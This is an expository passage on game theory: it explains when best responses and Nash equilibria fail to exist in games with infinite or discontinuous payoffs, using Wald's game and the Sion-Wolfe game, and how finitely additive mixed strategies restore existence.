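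Zoble gives an example with a stranger recommendation, assuming the axiom of constructibility. Player 2 again plays a random sequence x, and the device tells player 1 to guess x at high stakes, where a correct guess pays 0 and a wrong one pays −1. Player 1 could also guess at low stakes, where a wrong guess pays −1/2, or name a sequence y, which pays 1 if y = f(x) and 0 otherwise. The function f is defined for every x, but no measurable rule matches it with positive probability.

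A high-stakes guess is not a best response to any belief. If player 1 has any doubt about x, the same guess at low stakes has a smaller expected loss, and if player 1 is certain of x, naming f(x) gives a payoff of 1. But no measurable rule does better on average than following the recommendations, so a device can satisfy deviation stability while always recommending actions that no rational player would take. Conditional rationality rules this out because it requires that, with probability 1, actions are consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality. Zoble therefore argues that it should define correlated equilibrium.

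## When do best responses and equilibria fail to exist?

Measurability lets us calculate the expected payoff of each action, but it does not ensure that any action has the highest one. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a cost of 2 per unit. A single customer will pay up to 20 for one unit and buys from the cheaper firm, or tosses a coin if the prices are equal. If firm 2 charges 10, firm 1's expected profit from charging p is

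- p − 2 if p is below 10;
- 4 if p is exactly 10;
- 0 if p is above 10.

Firm 1 wants to undercut firm 2 by as little as possible, but for any price below 10, the price halfway between it and 10 earns more. Its profit can get arbitrarily close to 8 without reaching it. Mixing over prices does not help, because an average of profits below 8 is also below 8. Firm 1 therefore has no best response, although its payoff function is bounded and measurable. If prices had to be in whole cents, the best response would be 9.99.

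This game still has an equilibrium, in which both firms charge 2. In other games, a missing best response rules out any equilibrium. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) gives an example with two shops on a street from 0 to 1. Customers live evenly along the street and go to the nearer shop. Player 1 must locate between 0 and 0.8 and player 2 between 0.8 and 1, and they share the customers equally if both choose 0.8. Player 2 does best at 0.8 whatever player 1 does. Player 1 then gets (x + 0.8)/2 at any location x below 0.8. This payoff approaches 0.8 as x does, but drops to 0.5 at 0.8 itself, so player 1 has no best response. The game therefore has no equilibrium, but it has approximate ones, since player 1's regret at x = 0.8 − 2ε is only ε.

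### What compactness and continuity guarantee

To prove that a player has a best response, we can take a sequence of actions whose payoffs approach the supremum. If the action set is compact, a subsequence converges to an action in the set. If the payoff function is also continuous, the payoff from that action equals the supremum, so the action is a best response.

In the pricing example, firm 1 has no best response because its profit jumps. The prices 9.9, 9.99, 9.999 and so on converge to 10, which firm 1 is allowed to charge, but its profit drops to 4 at that price. A best response can also fail to exist when payoffs are continuous. Suppose a player gets x for choosing any x from 0 up to but not including 1. The actions 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge to 1, which is not available.

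Berge's maximum theorem describes how best responses vary with the opponents' actions. If A_i is nonempty and compact, and u_i is continuous in all players' actions together, then the highest payoff player i can attain is a continuous function of a_-i. The best responses to each a_-i form a nonempty compact set, and BR_i has a closed graph. The proof that the graph is closed takes limits, as in finite games. It uses continuity because a best response could stop being optimal in the limit if its payoff jumped down there or an alternative's payoff jumped up.

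Compactness and continuity do not guarantee an equilibrium in pure actions, because the set of best responses may not be convex. For example, suppose player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from 0 to 1. Player 1 wants to minimize (x − y)², and player 2 wants to maximize it. Player 1 does best by matching y, while player 2 does best by choosing 0 or 1, as far from x as possible, so there is no equilibrium in pure actions. There is a mixed equilibrium in which player 1 chooses 1/2 and player 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

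Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game with finitely many players, compact action sets and continuous payoffs always has a mixed equilibrium. The proof resembles the one for finite games, but it needs a definition of convergence for mixtures over infinitely many actions. A sequence of mixtures converges if the expected value of every continuous function converges. The two conditions then enter at different steps:

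- Compact action sets make the set of mixtures compact.
- Continuous payoffs make expected payoffs continuous in the mixtures, since convergence is defined by the averages of continuous functions.

We can now apply Berge's theorem to mixtures instead of actions, so best responses exist and have a closed graph. Each player's best responses also form a convex set, as in finite games. An extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions then gives an equilibrium. Glicksberg and Ky Fan each published such an extension in 1952.

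The example of the shops on the street shows how the argument fails when payoffs jump. If both players must choose from a fine grid that includes 0.8, player 1 chooses the last point before 0.8 and player 2 chooses 0.8. As the grid becomes finer, player 1's location approaches 0.8, and the payoffs approach 0.8 for player 1 and 0.2 for player 2. But if both players are at 0.8, each gets 0.5, because player 1 is no longer to the left of player 2.

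### Wald's game: the larger integer wins

A game that Abraham Wald described in 1945 has no equilibria, not even approximate ones. Two players each name a positive integer. The player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, and if they tie, both get 0.

Suppose player 2 names each n with probability 1/2^n. Player 1 can then win with probability 127/128 by naming 8. Holzman (2025), in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games*, gives a short proof that player 1 can bring the probability of winning as close to 1 as desired against any countably additive mixture. Player 2's probabilities add up to 1, so for any ε > 0 there is a number N such that player 2 names a number above N with probability less than ε. Player 1 then wins with probability greater than 1 − ε by naming N + 1.

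At any pair of mixtures, each player could therefore get a payoff arbitrarily close to 1 by changing strategy. The players' current expected payoffs sum to 0, so their regrets sum to 2, and at least one player has a regret of 1 or more. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

If the players may not name numbers above N, both name N in equilibrium and tie. As N grows, these equilibria do not converge to any countably additive mixture, because each fixed integer has probability zero once N exceeds it.

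In a finite zero-sum game, the most that player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. In Wald's game, these two numbers are −1 and 1. Wald also showed that a zero-sum game has approximate equilibria if one player has finitely many actions and the other has countably many. For games in which one player wins and the other loses, Holzman showed that the two guaranteed values agree in a game and in every game made from it by deleting actions if and only if none of these games is a copy of Wald's game with ties going to one player.

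### The Sion-Wolfe game: compact action sets are not enough

Wald's action sets are not compact. In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a zero-sum game with compact action sets that also has no approximate equilibrium when the permitted regret is small enough. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from 0 to 1. Player 1's payoff is

- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2;
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2;
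- 1 otherwise.

Khan and colleagues describe the game as a contest over two battlefields. Each player has one unit of force to divide between the battlefields. Player 1 sends x to the first and player 2 sends y, and each sends the rest to the second, where player 2 already has half a unit. The larger force wins each battlefield. Player 1 gets 1 for winning one battlefield and losing the other, 0 for tying one and losing the other, and −1 for losing both.

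Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. To see that no countably additive mixture guarantees more, let q be the probability that x is below 1/2. If player 2 chooses 1, player 1's expected payoff is at most q. If player 2 chooses a number slightly below 1/2, player 1 loses whenever x is smaller than that number. Countable additivity ensures that almost all of the probability q lies below the number if it is close enough to 1/2, so player 1's expected payoff is then close to 1 − 2q. The smaller of q and 1 − 2q is at most 1/3.

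Player 2 can hold player 1's expected payoff to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. No countably additive mixture does better for player 2, because player 1 can always get at least 3/7, or arbitrarily close to it, by choosing the best of 0, 1 and a number slightly below 1/2.

The gap between 3/7 and 1/3 is 2/21. At any pair of mixtures, the two players' regrets sum to at least this amount, so at least one player's regret is 1/21 (about 0.048) or more.

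Khan and colleagues studied what happens if the players choose from large finite sets instead. Suppose first that both may choose only multiples of 0.01. After repeated deletion of weakly dominated actions, which are never better and sometimes worse than some other strategy, three actions remain for each player:

| | Player 2: 0.49 | Player 2: 0.5 | Player 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: 0** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
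| **Player 1: 0.49** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Player 1: 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entries are player 1's payoffs. In equilibrium, each player plays their three actions, in the order shown, with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Player 1's expected payoff is 2/5.

If player 2 may also choose 0.495, player 1's equilibrium payoff falls to 1/3. If player 1 has this extra option instead, the payoff is 3/7. The payoff therefore depends on which player can get closer to 1/2 from below, however fine the grids are. The payoffs 1/3 and 3/7 equal the two guaranteed values of the original game.

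Khan and colleagues conclude that a game on a continuum is not fully specified until we know which large finite sets the continuum represents. Requiring both players to use the same grid would select 2/5. Khan and colleagues accept this as a possible reading, but say that theory gives no simple guidance on whether the grids should be equal.

### Equilibria in spite of jumps

Many economic games have discontinuous payoffs and still have equilibria. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, reviews conditions that guarantee an equilibrium in such games, including several that Reny introduced or developed in 1999. The basic results concern pure actions and assume that action sets are compact and convex, payoffs are bounded, and averaging two of a player's actions never gives that player less than the worse of the two. The two firms, which engage in Bertrand competition, satisfy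 these assumptions if prices must lie between 0 and 20.

Player i can secure a payoff α at a profile a if some action earns player i at least α against a_-i and every opponent profile close enough to it. A game is payoff secure if, at every profile a and for every ε > 0, each player i can secure u_i(a) − ε. The action that secures this payoff may differ from a_i. In the pricing game, if both firms charge 10, each expects a profit of 4. Firm 1 can secure 7.9 by charging 9.9, because firm 2's price stays above 9.9 if it changes only slightly. More generally, a firm making a profit can secure almost all of it by lowering its price slightly, and any other firm can secure 0 by charging 2. The pricing game is therefore payoff secure.

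A game is reciprocally upper semicontinuous if, whenever one player's payoff jumps down at the limit of a sequence of profiles, some other player's payoff jumps up. Leo Simon introduced the condition in 1987. In the pricing game, when firm 2 charges 10 and firm 1's price approaches 10 from below, firm 1's profit approaches 8 and firm 2's is 0. At the limit each expects 4, so firm 1's profit jumps down and firm 2's jumps up. The pricing game always meets the condition because total profit does not jump when the customer switches firms at a common price.

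Together, these two conditions imply a weaker one, better-reply security, which is also enough for a pure equilibrium to exist. Suppose a is not an equilibrium, and take any sequence of profiles that converges to a and whose payoff profiles converge to some α. Better-reply security requires that some player i can secure more than α_i at a. If both firms charge 10, nearby prices can give payoffs close to (8,0), (0,8) or (4,4). Firm 2 can secure 7.9 by charging 9.9 in the first case, firm 1 can do so in the second, and either firm can in the third. Which player can secure more may therefore depend on how the prices approach 10.

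The existence proofs work by contradiction. If a game had no equilibrium, then at every profile some player would have a better reply. Under the security conditions, these replies can be combined into a correspondence with a fixed point. At this fixed point, some player's action would be strictly better than itself, which is impossible.

The conditions fail in the pricing game if firm 2's cost is 6 instead of 2. When firm 2 charges 6 and firm 1's price approaches 6 from below, firm 1's profit approaches 4. When both charge 6, firm 1's profit drops to 2, but firm 2 gains nothing because it sells at cost. Firm 2 cannot secure a profit, and firm 1 cannot secure more than 4, so better-reply security fails too. This game has no pure equilibrium, but it has a mixed one in which firm 1 charges 6 and firm 2 picks a price uniformly between 6 and 7. A tie then has probability 0, and if firm 1 raised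 its price, it would lose more profit from missed sales than it would gain from the higher price. This shows that the conditions, though sufficient for an equilibrium, are not necessary.

First-price auctions show why the weaker condition, better-reply security, is useful. In Reny's example, two bidders have independent values between 1 and 3. If both bid 1 − 1/n when their value is at most 2 and bid 1 otherwise, each expects 5/8 + 1/(8n), which approaches 5/8 as n grows. In the limit both always bid 1, and each expects only 1/2, because bidders with high values no longer always beat those with low ones. Both payoffs jump down, so the game is not reciprocally upper semicontinuous. But a bidder who always bids 9/8 can secure at least 3/4, which is more than 5/8, so better-reply security still holds at this limit.

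*On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) shows that neither payoff security nor reciprocal upper semicontinuity alone is enough to guarantee an equilibrium. Carmona notes that the Sion-Wolfe game satisfies both, but it does not satisfy the assumption about averaging a player's own actions, so the theorem on pure equilibria does not apply.

To prove that a mixed equilibrium exists, we can apply the same theorem to mixtures instead of actions. But its conditions must then hold for mixtures, and the Sion-Wolfe game is not payoff secure in this sense. Player 1 can protect against small changes near a tie at x = y by switching to 1, and near a tie at y = x + 1/2 by switching to 0, but against a mixture, one strategy has to deal with all of these possibilities at once.

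Better-reply security can hold in a game and fail after an increasing transformation of the payoffs, even though this does not change the pure equilibria. Reny therefore also gives conditions that depend only on how the players rank outcomes.

### Letting the solution break ties

In 1990, Leo Simon and William Zame proposed treating payoffs at a jump as only partly determined, so that the theorist can choose them from the limits of nearby payoff profiles and averages of those limits. They proved that some choice gives the game a mixed equilibrium. For the shops on the street, we can assign player 1 the 80% of customers to the left when both locate at 0.8. The payoffs there become 0.8 and 0.2, and both players locating at 0.8 is an equilibrium.

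Changing the rule for ties makes sense if the original rule was an arbitrary simplification. Khan and colleagues object that in an auction, for instance, the rule for ties is part of the game, so changing it means analysing a different game. They note that Jackson and Swinkels have proved that the choice of rule does not matter for a large class of auctions.

Changing payoffs at jumps can also make a player reject a good action. In an example adapted from Stinchcombe, a player gets y for choosing any y above 0 and up to 1, and gets 2 for choosing 0, so 0 is strictly better than every other action. As y approaches 0, the payoff for choosing y also approaches 0. If we use this limit as the new payoff for choosing 0, the player chooses 1, which is strictly dominated in the original game.

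### Equilibria in finitely additive strategies

Khan and colleagues keep the payoffs unchanged but allow more mixed strategies. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if mixed strategies need only be finitely additive. This holds even if there are infinitely many players, the action sets have no notion of distance or convergence, and the payoff functions are not measurable.

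A finitely additive mixed strategy can represent a price "just under 10". It gives probability 1 to every interval from 10 − ε up to but not including 10, and probability 0 to each individual price. Countable additivity would rule this out, because the intervals from 9 to 9.9, from 9.9 to 9.99 and so on, each without its upper endpoint, all have probability 0 but together have probability 1. Against a rival who charges 10, the strategy has an expected profit of 8, because for every ε > 0 the profit is within ε of 8 with probability 1.

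Expected payoffs are harder to define when several players use such strategies. Call the event that each player's action lies in a given set a rectangle. Independent mixtures determine the probability of every rectangle and every finite union of rectangles. In Wald's game, however, the event that player 1 names the larger number can be written only as an infinite union of rectangles. Many joint distributions therefore match the two mixtures on every rectangle but differ on which player is likely to win.

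Khan and colleagues make the joint distribution μ part of the equilibrium. This distribution must assign each rectangle the product of the individual probabilities, and each player's expected payoff is the average of u_i under μ. To evaluate a deviation by player i, they replace i's action with an action b_i and keep the distribution of the others' actions under μ. The distribution μ is an equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating to any single action.

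Using the same joint distribution for every player can rule out outcomes that are equilibria under another definition. Suppose both firms, again with costs of 2, charge just under 20, the most the customer will pay. Any fixed price below 20 then undercuts the other firm with probability 1. This outcome is a best-response equilibrium under Milchtaich's definition, which also allows finitely additive strategies, because that definition compares only the payoffs of fixed actions against the opponents' mixtures. It is not an equilibrium under the definition of Khan and colleagues. The firms' total profit is 18, so under any joint distribution at least one firm expects no more than 9, and that firm could earn 17.9 by charging 19.9.

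### Why Karlin's claim failed

In 1950, Samuel Karlin claimed that every zero-sum game on the unit square with bounded measurable payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies. He averaged the payoff over one player's action and then over the other's, and assumed that the order did not matter. Yanovskaya pointed out in 1970 that Fubini's theorem guarantees this for countably additive strategies but not for finitely additive ones.

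Suppose both players' strategies in Wald's game give probability 0 to each integer. If we fix player 1's integer and average over player 2's, player 2 has the larger number with probability 1, so player 1 expects −1 from every integer. If we instead fix player 2's integer and average over player 1's, player 2 expects −1 from every integer. These expected payoffs sum to −2, but in a zero-sum game they must sum to 0.

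Khan and colleagues' counterexample to Karlin's claim is similar. The players choose numbers from 0 to infinity, which we can compress into the unit interval. Larger finite numbers always give higher payoffs, but infinity is strictly dominated. If each player averages over the opponent's choice first, their best responses go beyond every finite number. Each then expects a payoff of −1, although no outcome of a zero-sum game can give both players −1.

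### What an equilibrium of Wald's game looks like

Khan and colleagues show that if both players in Wald's game use strategies that give each integer probability 0, every joint distribution consistent with these strategies is an equilibrium. A player who deviates to any single integer loses with probability 1 and gets −1, the lowest possible payoff. Player 1's equilibrium payoff can be any number r from −1 to 1, and player 2's is then −r.

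When two players each name an integer and the larger number wins, one way to narrow down the equilibria is to keep only limits of equilibria in finite games whose action sets eventually include every integer. In each finite game, both players name the largest number available to them, so player 1's payoff is 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether player 1's largest number is above, equal to or below player 2's. Player 1's payoff in the limit must therefore also be 1, 0 or −1.

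The general existence proof also uses finite games, and it is simplest with finitely many players. For each finite list of actions and each ε > 0, take the set of ε-equilibria of all finite games that include those actions. This set is nonempty by Nash's theorem. Any finite number of these sets have a member in common, because we can combine their lists of actions and use the smallest ε.

The set of finitely additive distributions is compact, so some distribution lies in the closure of each of these sets. This distribution is an equilibrium because the finite games eventually include every deviation and, for every ε > 0, no deviation gains more than ε.

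The set of mixed strategies is compact because the probabilities need only be finitely additive. Finite additivity still holds in the limit, since each equation it requires involves only finitely many probabilities, but countable additivity can be lost, as it is when players name larger and larger integers. The proof also defines convergence by the averages of all bounded functions, not just continuous ones, so expected payoffs cannot jump at the limit. Glicksberg had to assume compact action sets and continuous payoffs to get the same two properties.

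### Does the order of averaging favour one player?

Earlier authors often chose an order of averaging as part of the rules. Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies*, reports Heath and Sudderth's result that this gives Wald's game a value but favours the player whose number we average over first, although the game itself is symmetric. Capraro proposes a symmetric solution in which neither player has an advantage and the value is 0.

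Capraro and Scarsini (2013), in *Existence of equilibria in countable games*, instead average over the possible orders. In one class of games they study, players name positive or negative integers and payoffs depend only on the total. They prove that these games have an equilibrium that does not depend on the weight on each order. In this equilibrium, the players use distributions that stay the same when we add a constant to every number.

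Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva (2017), in *Zero-sum games with charges*, consider a pessimistic player who expects the worst payoff consistent with the two mixtures. In zero-sum games with countably many actions, such a player can guarantee the same amount with finitely additive strategies as with countably additive ones. Any improvement in a player's guarantee in these games therefore comes from how we resolve the ambiguity about the payoff, not from the additional strategies alone.

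With three players, even the expected payoff from a fixed action can be ambiguous. In an example by Milchtaich, players 1 and 2 choose numbers s_1 and s_2 strictly between 0 and 1 and want them to be as small as possible. Player 3 gets the smaller of s_2/s_1 and 1. If players 1 and 2 both choose "just above 0", player 3's expected payoff is 0 when we average over s_2 first, but 1 when we average over s_1 first. Milchtaich's concept requires a definite expected payoff for each fixed action, so this game has no best-response equilibrium. The ambiguity cannot arise with two players and bounded payoffs if every set of actions has a probability, because once one player's action is fixed, there is only the other player's mixture to average over.

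Khan and colleagues reply that limits of finite equilibria avoid the choice of an order. In each finite game the players mix independently and the order makes no difference. The joint distributions of these games converge to one that gives every rectangle the right probability, and this limit determines the payoffs from both equilibrium play and deviations. This answers the objection about order, but one player can still have an advantage that the original game does not specify. In Wald's game and the Sion-Wolfe game, that advantage now comes from the choice of finite action sets.

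Another objection is that players may deviate only to single actions. If player 1's expected payoff in Wald's game is −1, they lose with probability 1 and would like to name larger numbers, but switching to any single integer would not help. Khan and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that a deviation to another finitely additive strategy has no definite payoff until we specify the limiting process behind it.

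### Can anyone play such a strategy?

A player can carry out an ordinary mixture, at least approximately, with dice or a random number generator. No such device can draw a price that is below 10 by less than every positive amount, because any price it draws is some positive amount below 10. The proofs that finitely additive distributions on all sets exist also rely on the axiom of choice and do not construct explicit examples.

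Milchtaich accepts that players may be unable to play these strategies, and treats a mixed strategy as an outside observer's possibly incomplete description of what a player will do. "Just under 10" then means that the observer expects the price to be below 10 but above any given lower price.

Khan and colleagues interpret the strategies as summaries of large finite games. A firm that must charge whole cents can undercut a rival by one cent, and a player in a finite version of Wald's game can name the largest number allowed. Khan and colleagues argue that a countably additive limit loses information that mattered in the finite games, such as who was closer to 1/2. They think critics would need "a principled repudiation of the validity of finite approximations to games".

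Allowing only countably additive mixtures can exclude an equilibrium with a higher payoff. In one example, two players always receive the same payoff. Player 1 chooses a number x from 0 to 1 and one of two options, α or β, and player 2 chooses a number y from 0 to 1. Option α gives each player (2 − x)(2 − y). Option β gives each player 1.5(1 + x)(1 + y) if both numbers are below 1, and 0 otherwise. In the only countably additive equilibrium, player 1 chooses α, x = y = 0, and the payoff is 4. With β and numbers just below 1, the players can get arbitrarily close to 6, and finitely additive strategies allow an equilibrium of this kind with a payoff of exactly 6.

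Glicksberg's theorem applies when action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous. In these games, allowing finitely additive strategies does not change the predicted payoffs, because each finitely additive equilibrium corresponds to a countably additive one with the same expected payoffs.

Games with several moves raise a further problem, because we can approximate them by finite games in more than one way. We can replace the actions available at each move with a large finite set, or we can take a large finite set of each player's complete plans. Khan and colleagues cite a game by Stinchcombe in which these two methods lead to substantively different strategic situations.
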